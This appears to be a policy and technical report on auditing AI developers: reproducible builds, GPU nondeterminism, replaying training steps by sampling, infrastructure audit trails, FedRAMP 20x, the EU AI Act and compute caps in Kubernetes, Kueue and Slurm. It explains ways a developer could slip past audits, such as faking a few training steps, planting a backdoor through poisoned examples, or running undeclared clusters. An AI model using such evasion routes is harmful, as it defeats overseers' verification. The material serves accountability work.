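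The Python results matter most here because AI developers write most of their training code in Python. Only 28% of Python packages matched in December 2017, but 98% did in April 2023. The rate fell to 6% in June 2020 because an update to pip, Python's installer, changed how it compiled files. Pinning that version of pip would not have helped, because the fault was in that version. Even at 98%, an image with 200 Python packages would contain three or four mismatches on average, and one is enough to change the image's digest. Nvidia also distributes much of its GPU software only as binaries, which outsiders can identify by hash but cannot rebuild.

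Still, these rates are good for software that was mostly not written with reproducibility in mind. Of 100 randomly chosen fixes that made a package reproducible, 93 did not mention reproducibility.

### Why identical declarations give different outputs

Even if the auditor has rebuilt everything, down to the last byte of the image, the model may still give different answers. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which rounds back to −65,504 because the format cannot represent it, and then adding 65,504 gives 0.

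Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a common explanation for varying answers is mostly wrong for serving. The explanation is that a GPU splits a long sum among its cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, so the partial sums can be combined in a different order each time. When the researchers multiplied the same two matrices on the same GPU 1,000 times, they got the same bits every time.

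They blame batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its GPU routines choose how to split each sum partly according to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same question twice may therefore get different rounding, and sometimes a different answer. A declaration that fixes the model, the image and the GPU still cannot control how many other people are using the service at that moment.

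To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of one). They still got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed a close choice between two words, and every later word depended on that choice.

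The fix is to split sums the same way regardless of batch size. A standard routine might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 to use four cores. The new attention routine always uses groups of 256, which leaves 232 in the last. With such routines, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The new routines are slower. In a separate speed test on one GPU with a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the routines and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 62% longer, which is a throughput loss of about 38%, not the 61.5% given in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The same paper reports that SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the overhead to about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that work,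 which builds on the same routines.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) finds that outputs also change when engineers split a model across a different number of GPUs, and offers another set of routines to prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab does not claim that results carry over to other GPUs or other versions of PyTorch. A changed answer in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a developer has swapped the model, and a developer who has swapped it can blame the change on these conditions.

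### Identical bits in training

Training makes rounding differences worse because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so an early difference affects every later step. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the models still diverged. Models from different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy yet make different predictions on individual examples.

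Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, meaning the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, meaning the same bits on different hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, aim only for determinism. Their system checks fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer. With this setup, they replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. At 7 billion parameters, training took 13% to 50% longer than normal, and the overhead grew with the length of the text sequences. Almost all of it came from the deterministic GPU routines, while hashing the state and saving checkpoints added less than 1%.

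OPEN-1B aims to produce bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. It relies on RepOps, a library of reproducible operations that *Verde* (2025) also describes. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on all hardware and matches the behavior of the least capable chip. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. Gensyn used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which took 27.8 days of computing. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the repeated steps produced the same hashes.

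Training OPEN-1B with ordinary PyTorch would have been about five times faster on the same machines. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth of the training text that went into OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on most of the benchmarks the paper reports. Gensyn also calls RepOps proprietary, so an auditor who uses it to check OPEN-1B relies on Gensyn's own arithmetic.

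Two other methods let an auditor use different hardware from the developer's without RepOps. Srivastava and colleagues have the developer calculate in higher precision than the model needs, round the results, and record the rounding direction in close cases, so that an auditor with a different GPU can round the same way. They tested this on models of up to 117 million parameters. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips order and round their sums, and wrote a program that repeats a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. The developer doesn't have to change any GPU routines, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the developer used. This adds almost no overhead for the developer, but it covers only matrix multiplication, and a CPU is far too slow to repeat more than small pieces of a large run.

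None of these experiments used a model close to the size of a leading developer's. A company that spends months on a training run would hardly accept a fivefold slowdown. A penalty of 13% to 50% would also be expensive, but a regulator could at least argue for it.

### Checking a run by replaying part of it

Once a replay gives identical bits, the auditor can test a sample of the run instead of repeating all of it. In ReplayAudit, the developer records a hash of every training step and saves a checkpoint every few steps. Besides the weights, each checkpoint must contain the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random generator and the position in the data, or the next step will come out differently. After the run, the developer seals the records by combining the hashes into one. A random draw selects the steps to check only after the records are sealed, because a developer who knew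 the selection beforehand could do those steps honestly and fake the others. For each selected step, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results with the sealed record.

If k of the N steps are false and the auditor checks s at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are. The real odds are somewhat better, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the target. With a checkpoint every five steps, the chance of covering one of five false steps rises from 23% to 55%.

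For long runs, the chance that random checks find a false step depends mainly on the share of steps that are false. If a developer faked 1% of a run as long as OPEN-1B's, which had 80,957 steps, 230 random checks would find a false step with 90% probability. Those checks would cover less than 0.3% of the run. But each check has to start from a saved checkpoint. Gensyn published one every 100 steps, so reaching a randomly chosen step from the preceding checkpoint would take about 50 steps of replay on average. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this replay but takes more storage.

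Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer who skips much of the training to save money, but it can easily miss one who secretly adds a little. If a single step is false, the auditor needs to check 90% of the run to have a 90% chance of finding it. Checking later steps does not help, because the developer can compute them correctly from the altered weights. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until together they have covered the whole run. By Gensyn's own figures, that would take the equivalent of one H100 running for roughly 3.7 years, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

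Xia and colleagues concentrated checks on steps where the reported loss (the model's error) or the size of the weight update looked unusual. When the cheating consisted of a changed learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When it consisted of skipped updates, the unusual-looking steps were the wrong ones to check, and the audit took 38% longer than with random choice. The researchers set the number of checks using knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not have.

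When the developer and the auditor have different GPUs, some systems accept a small difference between their results. *SciCheck* (2026) replays random segments of training and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how much the weights changed during the segment. This is more convenient, but Xia and colleagues object that a cheater can accumulate many small changes that each stay within the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues avoid tolerances and have the auditor repeat the entire run. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the saved checkpoints finds the first step where the two runs differ, so a judge needs to recompute only that step.

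### What an outsider can test

An evaluation is easier to rerun than training. A tester with the model's weights, a complete manifest and batch-independent routines could repeat a safety test on the same type of hardware and expect the same transcripts, so any difference would need an explanation. The slowdown of a third to two thirds applies only while the test runs, and evaluations use far less computing power than training. A tester who can reach the model only over the internet would need the developer to switch on the batch-independent routines, and would have to trust that the service runs the model listed in the manifest.

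Claims about training are harder to test, and the auditor needs the data, code and checkpoints, which companies regard as their most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes replaying segments of the training run inside a data centre that both sides trust, and rates this as moderately feasible within one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could combine segments from different training runs and present them as one run. It suggests running lightweight tests on every segment and replaying a few.

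A successful replay also provides no evidence about work that the developer never declared. It can confirm that the steps in the record for run-0417 happened as described, but the developer may have trained another model on other machines or continued training this one after sealing the record.

*Unlearning at Scale* notes that an exact replay guarantee generally cannot be added to a conventionally trained model later if the developer did not fix the settings and save suitable checkpoints during training. An auditor who arrives a year after `pretrain-0417` could rebuild its environment and perhaps train a similar model. He could check that specific run only if the company had committed, before training began, to using the slower routines and keeping the checkpoints.

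## What can an auditor learn from definitions, logs and policy records?

Without a replay, the auditor has to rely on what the company's systems recorded while engineers ordered the machines for `pretrain-0417`, submitted the job and ran it. The records show who started the job, which image it used, which rules it passed and how long it held 1,024 GPUs, but not what the GPUs calculated. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a regulator who wants to know how much computing power went into a model needs the number of GPUs and the hours, not an exact match of the weights.

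### The trail of one job

Suppose the company rents its 128 nodes from a cloud provider, orders them with Terraform, and checks each job with both Open Policy Agent and Kubernetes' built-in rule. The job could then leave six records.

| Record | What it shows | What it does not show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed change in Git | The files before and after the edit, the author, the approver, the date | Whether anyone submitted this version to the cluster | Repository administrators, who can rewrite the history or waive the review |
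| Terraform plan | The 128 nodes that the edit would add, with their type and region | Whether the order succeeded; anything built outside Terraform | Whoever controls the storage where the company keeps its plans |
| Policy decision log | The job as the engine received it, the version of the rules, the result | Jobs that never reached the engine; what the job did afterwards | The engine's administrators, who also choose what it logs |
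| Kubernetes audit log | The account that submitted the job, the time and, if detailed enough, the whole job file | The person behind the account; activity inside the containers | Administrators of the API server and of the log storage |
| Scheduler's accounting record | Start and end times, the nodes and GPUs that the job held | What the GPUs calculated | Cluster administrators |
| Billing record | The hours for which the provider charged for each machine | Which job ran on the machine | The provider; the company can alter only its own copy |

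The auditor can join these records because they share identifiers. Kubernetes gives the job a unique ID, and each of its 128 pods lists that ID as its owner's. The auditor needs this link because the job controller created the pods, so searching the audit log for the researcher's name finds the job but not its pods. Each pod's entry includes its node, and on most clouds the node's entry contains the provider's ID for the machine, which also appears on a detailed bill. To erase the run, someone would have to change all of these records consistently, including the bill, which the provider holds.

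For judging whether a rule worked, the decision log is the most useful of the six. Simplified, an entry might look like this:

```
time: 2 March 2026, 09:14:07
rules: training-jobs, revision 5d20
input: job pretrain-0417, run-0417, 128 pods of 8 GPUs,
       image sha256:9f2c...
result: no objections
```

An auditor can use the revision number in a policy decision log to fetch that version of the rules from Git, run it on the logged input and check whether the result matches. Unlike a training run, a policy decision takes milliseconds to repeat on a laptop, as long as the rule did not consult an outside service or the current time.

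Administrators decide how complete a decision log is. Open Policy Agent keeps no decision log until they switch it on, and they can write rules that remove sensitive fields or drop some entries. Under heavy load, Open Policy Agent may also discard entries it has not yet sent to storage. Kubernetes' built-in engine has no separate decision log. It can add notes to the cluster's audit log, but a job that passes leaves a note only if the rule's author wrote one into the rule.

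The Kubernetes audit log has similar settings. If administrators supply no audit policy, the API server logs nothing. At the "metadata" level, the log would show that the researcher created a job called `pretrain-0417`, but not that it needed 1,024 GPUs. By default, Kubernetes also deletes its records of which pod went to which node after an hour, and the job's own entry disappears when somebody deletes the job. An auditor who arrives a year later would find only what the company had exported to lasting storage.

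Cloud providers can protect some records from changes by their customers. AWS's CloudTrail service, which logs calls to the provider's programming interface, keeps the last 90 days of administrative calls in a history that customers cannot edit. For longer archives, it can sign a hash of the log files every hour, so an auditor can detect later edits. Customers can still stop the archive from recording, so these measures are good evidence that nobody changed an entry but much weaker evidence that the log is complete.

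### How drift detection runs

The audit trail mostly records requests, and drift detection covers some of the time between them. In a typical setup, a scheduled process runs `terraform plan` every night with credentials that can read the infrastructure but not change it. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, the command returns 0 if nothing differs from the files, 2 if something does, and 1 if the check itself failed. The process opens a ticket on a 2. Teams should treat a 1 as an alarm too, because on a dashboard that counts only differences, a check that crashes every night looks the same as one that finds nothing.

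An agent inside the cluster, such as the open-source GitOps tool Argo CD, compares the live objects with the files in Git every few minutes and marks any that differ. It reverses a manual change only if an administrator has configured it to.

A year of clean nightly results shows that the declared machines matched their files at each of the 365 checks. The results would not show a firewall setting that an engineer changed at nine in the morning and restored at six in the evening. The provider's log of calls would contain both changes, so the auditor should read the log alongside the nightly results.

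The larger limit is that Terraform compares only the objects it manages. A company can narrow this gap by taking the provider's inventory of an account, removing everything Terraform manages and investigating the undeclared objects that remain. But this works only for accounts the auditor knows about. If the company opened a second account, rented machines from another provider or built a cluster in its own data center without declaring it in the Terraform files, then the repository, the plans, the decision log, the declared cluster's audit log and the drift reports would contain no trace of it, even if they were all accurate.

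### Testing for what nobody declared

Financial auditors check a company's books in two directions. To test whether a recorded sale happened, they start from the ledger and look for the delivery note. To test whether the ledger omits any sales, they start from an outside source, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and look for the ledger entries. Checking the six records against one another is mostly the first kind of test. Testing for an undeclared cluster is the second kind, so it has to start from a source that the company's engineers did not write.

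Bills are the easiest to use. Suppose the provider charged for the 128 nodes for 30 days, which is 92,160 node-hours, or 737,280 GPU-hours. If the scheduler's record shows `pretrain-0417` running for 28.5 days, that job accounts for 700,416 GPU-hours. The remaining 36,864 are 5% of the total, enough to keep 51 GPUs busy for the whole month. A gap of this size could come from waiting for nodes to start and replacing broken ones, or from a small job that ran outside the scheduler. The auditor would want the repair log before deciding between these explanations.

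The comparison covers only accounts whose bills the auditor receives. To find others, he can ask each large provider to list every account under the names of the company and its subsidiaries, or search the company's payments for cloud providers that its files don't mention. Neither method would reveal computing power that a partner lends for free.

For machines that the company owns, an auditor can check purchase and electricity records instead of the bill. Suppliers have their own records of how many GPUs they delivered, often with serial numbers, and the company's financial auditors already check that expensive equipment exists. Second-hand machines and machines in a partner's name are harder to trace this way. It is difficult to hide electricity use from the utility, but a meter measures a whole building. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU DGX H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 128 of them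 draw at most about 1.3 megawatts. At a site that uses 300 megawatts, this is 0.4% of the load, much less than the change in cooling power caused by the weather. An auditor could therefore use power records to find an undeclared data centre, but not to find an undeclared run the size of the researcher's inside a large one.

An auditor cannot tell from these outside records what a declared machine was doing. If somebody submitted a training run to the evaluation queue, the bills and accounting would still be correct and the drift report would be clean.

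### Evidence that software can read

An auditor who receives the six records from ten companies gets sixty formats. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which the US standards agency NIST develops, is meant to solve this. It defines structured files for a catalogue of security requirements, for a description of how a particular system meets them, for an assessor's plan and findings, and for the list of problems still to fix. Each finding refers to a requirement by its identifier, so software can follow the link from a rule to the evidence. A simplified finding about the example might read:

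```
requirement: CM-3, configuration change control
claim: a second person approves every change to training jobs
result: satisfied
collected: 3 November 2026
evidence: review 2291, decision log entries for run-0417
```

Software can check that a finding has all its parts and that the evidence it refers to exists, but not that the approver read the change. A false claim is still valid OSCAL if it is in the right format.

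The largest public trial of machine-readable evidence comes from FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its older path, Rev5, assesses a service at one point in time, mainly from paperwork. The new path, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025 and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks that the provider runs continuously. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) ties these checks to declarative infrastructure, arguing that because engineers configure modern cloud services through code, software can do most of a security assessment continuously, at least for simple services built for the cloud.

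FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists short statements of outcomes that providers report on. One is that the provider automatically tests and validates changes throughout deployment. The admission rule for training jobs would be reasonable evidence for that outcome.

Companies in the first phase of the pilot wanted this approach but understood it very differently. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, providers submitted 26 complete packages in the summer of 2025, and the reviewers finished only 13 before the phase ended. The packages ranged in quality from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The recap also claims that the approach improved confidence and overall security, but gives no measurements.

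A second phase, for more demanding security requirements, drew 14 qualifying submissions. In its recap, FedRAMP (2026) reports that consistent file structures, a clear definition of what would make a check fail, and assessors who had read the check's code all made reviews faster. Assessors also reported that they did not know how deep or wide their testing should go. That is a serious gap, because a provider's automated checks cover only what the provider thought of, and the assessor is supposed to find the rest.

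The final rules, released in June 2026, require a package that reflects the state of the service within the previous seven days. FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider responsible for the package's accuracy and completeness, so the party that might leave a cluster undeclared is also responsible for catching the omission. Continuous drift detection is recommended but not required for Class A, the new entry level.

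By early November 2026, the trial had recently become a working programme. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies had received limited pilot certifications, and that the final rules require more assurance than the pilot did. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to meet the final rules for Class C, the level for common enterprise services. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* counts seven Class A certifications and nearly 100 products in the process, including some from Anthropic, while OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot certification. Nobody had yet earned certification at Class D, the most demanding level. FedRAMP (2026) published proposed pilot requirements for that level in October. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits that it lacks the data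 to show it.

20x shows little about how well OSCAL works, because its packages are JSON files that follow FedRAMP's own, lighter schemas. FedRAMP proposed requiring structured data, including OSCAL, for the older Rev5 path, but most commenters objected that they had spent years on manual documents. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) therefore requires comprehensive machine-readable packages only for the highest class, with deadlines in 2027, and leaves the underlying structure to industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, FedRAMP will refuse new Rev5 applications from June 2027 and plans to retire the existing authorizations by the end of 2028. Agencies will still encounter OSCAL, since the May 2026 preview of the rules, in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), requires their compliance tools to read and produce both OSCAL and JSON.

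The trial is encouraging for AI governance as a test of the format, but it provides almost no evidence about the content. FedRAMP certifies the security of services that agencies buy, so a company's certification for its chatbot covers the systems that serve the chatbot. A research cluster that runs `pretrain-0417` would normally be out of scope.

### What researchers have built and tested

Academic work covers more of the AI lifecycle than FedRAMP does, but it has been used less in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews studies that turn principles such as accountability and fairness into working mechanisms. It includes 44 studies, 29 from a database search that returned 2,590 records and 15 from citations and recent conferences.

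Several of the 44 have built parts of the trail described above. Butt and others designed a pipeline that blocks a model from moving to its next stage unless the required evidence satisfies the rules. The pipeline also signs and stores the evidence. Nweke and Yeng linked each legal obligation to a technical control, an executable check and the resulting evidence, which their system can export as OSCAL. Another system combines hashes of the dataset, scripts, settings and weights into a single hash and records it on a distributed ledger, so that later changes to any of them can be detected. Most of the policy-as-code systems use Open Policy Agent or something similar.

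Nirujan and colleagues found strong prototypes and controlled experiments, but few studies that showed long-term use in production. They also caution that studies report their testing inconsistently, so their own ranking of maturity is a matter of judgement. Training received less attention than later stages, with 23 entries in their table of studies by stage, compared with 34 for deployment and 30 for monitoring. Only two of the studies that deal mainly with traceability cover training.

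Their selection also involved judgement. Two reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but a different team might well have chosen a different set of 44.

The review's findings on everyday practice may matter more to an auditor than the prototypes. It covers a study by Foalem and Khomh, who also led the survey of policy tools in public repositories, of 85 open-source machine-learning projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged training metrics, settings and system performance, and rarely logged fairness results or privacy parameters. Another study, of 53,925 repositories, found that developers adopted lightweight experiment-tracking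 tools far more readily than tools for monitoring drift or checking models after release. Developers apparently keep the records that help them with their own work. These include run times and settings, which are fairly useful for auditing computing power, but they are less likely to show whether a company did its safety tests.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the information in the trail, although it doesn't require the trail itself. Providers of general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XI, include the model's architecture, its training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data, the computing power used for training, the training time, and the known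 or estimated energy use. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The scheduler's records and the bills would supply the training time and most of the data needed to calculate the computing power used, although the auditor must still estimate how efficiently the GPUs worked. The Git history would help with the settings. Engineers have to write down the reasons for design choices, because no log contains them. A developer can meet Annex XI with a well-written document and a total calculated in any sensible way, without attaching any logs. But the Commission can demand further information and fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company that kept these records could defend its numbers much better.

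The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its documentation form has fields for the training time, the amount of computation and the method used to measure it. Signatories promise to keep the documentation for ten years after a model's release. The method field is the closest the Code comes to an audit trail, since a company must state there where its figure came from. Logs would be a good source for the figure, but an estimate would also be acceptable.

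In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor will need evidence to form an opinion. Reviewed changes, decision logs and accounting records would suit such an audit well, provided that the auditor is allowed to choose the sample and see bills as well as the company's own logs. An auditor who receives only a selection of reports can confirm that the selection is consistent, but is no closer to finding an undeclared cluster.

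California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but would not itself require developers to keep records. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, and each organisation would set its own standards of evidence, including how much weight to give the audit trail.

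According to the Associated Press, President Trump announced that leading technology companies had signed the White House accord of September 2026 to police themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the text covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls would normally want to see records of admission decisions and reviewed changes. However, the accord has no legal force, so a signatory that withheld its cluster logs from the auditor would face no penalty under it.

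## Can rules in code cap the compute a developer uses?

Once training has ended, a regulator can use the scheduler's records to work out how much computing power went into a model. A cap has to act earlier, by blocking any job that would use too much. Cluster software has had usage limits for years, but most restrict how many GPUs a team may hold at one moment, while laws on large AI models are based on the total number of operations that went into a model. A team can therefore stay within its GPU quota and still exceed any total by using the GPUs for long enough.

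### Caps on what a team holds

Kubernetes' own cap is the ResourceQuota, an object that an administrator creates in a namespace. This one limits the researcher's team to the 1,024 GPUs that her job needs:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: gpu-cap
  namespace: language-models
spec:
  hard:
    requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 1024
```

According to Kubernetes' *Policies*, the control plane rejects a request that would exceed a quota, with error code 403 and a message about the constraint. The quota counts only the GPUs of unfinished pods, so `pretrain-0417` fits exactly, and a second job gets no pods while the first is running. When the first job ends, the team has its full 1,024 GPUs again, and the quota doesn't record the 700,416 GPU-hours the job used.

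A quota covers only its own namespace, so anyone who can create a namespace can start a job in one without a quota. Kubernetes advises administrators to restrict who may change or delete quotas, for example with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Lowering a quota does not affect running pods, so an administrator who decides a run is too large has to stop it by hand.

Kueue, the add-on that can hold back a whole job until enough GPUs are free, gives quotas to queues. Queues in the same group, called a cohort, can borrow from one another. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* sets out the test for starting a job. Let N be the queue's own quota, U the number of GPUs it is using, B its borrowing limit and F the unused quota in the whole cohort. A job that needs g GPUs can start if

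g ≤ N − U, or if both g ≤ F and g ≤ N + B − U.

Suppose the pretraining queue has a quota of 768 GPUs, the evaluation queue has 256, and both are idle. The researcher's 1,024-GPU job is too large for the pretraining queue alone, but it can borrow the other 256 GPUs from the evaluation queue. If the pretraining queue had a borrowing limit of 128, the job would have to wait even though the evaluation queue's GPUs were idle, according to Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*. If the evaluators want their GPUs back after the job has started, Kueue makes them wait by default, but administrators can configure it to stop the borrower's job instead.

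Borrowing keeps expensive GPUs busy, but it makes the cap harder to determine, because a queue can use more than its own quota. In Kueue, administrators can also give the cohort quota beyond that of its queues, and an auditor who only added up the queues' quotas would miss this extra quota.

Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* describes a setting that records each team's past use and starts the jobs of lighter users first. The setting affects only the order of the queue, and Red Hat (2026), which ships its own build of Kueue, notes that it doesn't evict running workloads. A team with no competitors can therefore use every GPU indefinitely, so the setting doesn't cap total use. The recorded use also decays, with a half-life of one week in Kueue's example.

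Cloud providers cap their customers' accounts in much the same way. AWS sets a separate limit for each account in each region on how many virtual processors of each machine family can run at once. Its eight-GPU H100 machine has 192 virtual processors, so a customer who wants 128 of these machines needs a quota of 24,576. The limit doesn't restrict how long the machines run. The AWS Budgets service comes closer to capping a running total because it can stop machines when spending passes a set amount, but the customer chooses that amount, and a monthly budget resets each month.

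### A shared cluster at IBM Research

In *Taming the Wild West of Research Computing*, Pomponio, an engineer at IBM Research, gives a first-hand account of these caps on AI hardware. His team manages two large clusters for scientists, many of whom had little experience with Kubernetes. Some opened interactive sessions that held GPUs long after the work was done. Others started large jobs that needed no GPUs but ran on GPU nodes and used up the CPUs and memory there, so the GPUs sat idle while other people waited for them.

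The team gave each research project a namespace with a ResourceQuota. It stores the quotas and the exceptions to other rules as files in a Git repository, and Argo CD applies them to the clusters. Git therefore records any quota increase, such as one made before a conference deadline.

Quotas did not stop people from holding GPUs they weren't using. The team first planned to forbid commands such as `sleep infinity`, which keep an idle container running, but then realised that people started these containers so they could open a command line inside them later. A Kyverno rule now allows only cluster administrators to do that, except in namespaces on a list. This removes most of the reason to keep an idle container. A second Kyverno rule keeps jobs without GPUs off the GPU nodes. Kueue allocates the GPUs through one queue for each GPU type and a general queue, which has no quota of its own and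 borrows whatever is free.

Pomponio reports that problems such as contention for GPUs became much rarer and that administrators had less work, but he gives no figures. IBM Research's *Taming the Wild West of Research Computing*, the abstract of a talk about the project, claims a better quality of life for users and administrators, also without measurements. The claims are still plausible because a quota directly prevents one project from taking all the GPUs. Software was only part of the work. KubeFM's *How Policies Saved us a Thousand Headaches* (2025), an interview with Pomponio, lists winning support from stakeholders and explaining the new rules to users among its topics.

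The conditions were favourable because the users were careless at worst and the administrators who wrote the rules had authority over them. The case also provides no evidence about limits on total use. The quotas in Pomponio's published example add up to 12 GPUs, which the projects could use all year without breaking a rule.

### From GPUs to FLOP

To compare a quota with a legal threshold, a company has to convert GPUs and hours into FLOP, or floating-point operations:

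FLOP = GPUs × hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The peak rate is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, about 989 teraFLOP/s (989 × 10¹²) for an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization is the share of the peak that the program achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. At 40%, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, and 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, takes about 7.0 million GPU-hours.

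A team with a standing cap of 1,024 H100s passes that threshold after about 286 days. The researcher's 28.5-day run comes to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

A cap on each account looks safer than it is if a developer splits the work between accounts. An account with 256 GPUs reaches about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵. Four such accounts together reach 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. If the developer used all four for one model, for example by generating its training data in one account and training it in another, the model would pass the threshold although no account came near it. If the developer used them to train four unrelated models, none would pass. The quotas are the same in both cases, so the administrator would have to know what the accounts were used for to tell the cases apart.

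Utilization is the least certain number in the formula. For 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, it changes the result as follows:

| Utilization | GPU-hours needed | Time on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million | 381 days |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 286 days |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 190 days |
| 100% | 2.8 million | 114 days |

The scheduler records how long a job held its GPUs, but not how much computation they did. The "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool gives only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, so a chip can show 95% while performing 40% of its possible operations.

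The last row of the table gives a firm limit because no program can exceed the peak rate. A company that uses fewer than 2.8 million GPU-hours on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic cannot have reached 10²⁵ FLOP. The laws count operations regardless of precision, and the same chip performs about twice as many per second in an 8-bit format, which halves the limit to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

A cap in GPUs or GPU-hours also allows more compute whenever the company buys faster chips. Weighting each type of chip avoids this. Kueue's *Share Quotas Across Resource Flavors* converts GPUs into credits, with 100 for an Nvidia A100, 40 for the older V100 and 10 for the small T4, and limits the credits a queue may hold. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* describes similar weights for Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many research supercomputers use. Kueue's weights are meant to reflect value or price.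 To track FLOP, a company would set them in proportion to each chip's peak rate, which would give the T4 about 21 credits.

### A running total

Slurm can also limit total use, which neither ResourceQuota nor Kueue's quotas can do. Administrators attach limits to a "quality of service", or QOS, a named set of conditions under which jobs run. With these two commands they could set both kinds of cap for the language team:

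```
sacctmgr modify qos language-models set GrpTRES=gres/gpu=1024
sacctmgr modify qos language-models set GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=421000000
```

The first limits the team to 1,024 GPUs at a time, and further jobs wait when the team reaches that limit. The second gives it 421 million GPU-minutes in total, which is about 7.0 million GPU-hours, or just under 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. According to *Resource Limits*, the manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the scheduler kills a group's running jobs and starts no new ones when the group reaches a limit of the second kind. Administrators can instead choose a "safe" option, which starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers it to the end. This prevents Slurm from killing a training run when the allowance runs out, but Slurm also won't kill the job if somebody lowers the limit while it is running.

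By default, this total is not really a total. Slurm uses the same figures to share the cluster fairly, and for that purpose it lets past use fade. If a team holds G GPUs continuously and the half-life is h hours, its recorded use levels off at

G × h / ln 2.

With 1,024 GPUs and Slurm's default half-life of seven days, this is about 248,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the limit above, so the team could train for ten years without reaching it. Even a group running 28,000 GPUs around the clock would stay below the limit. To make the limit permanent, administrators have to turn fading off, either for the whole cluster or for the QOS alone, by setting its NoDecay flag.

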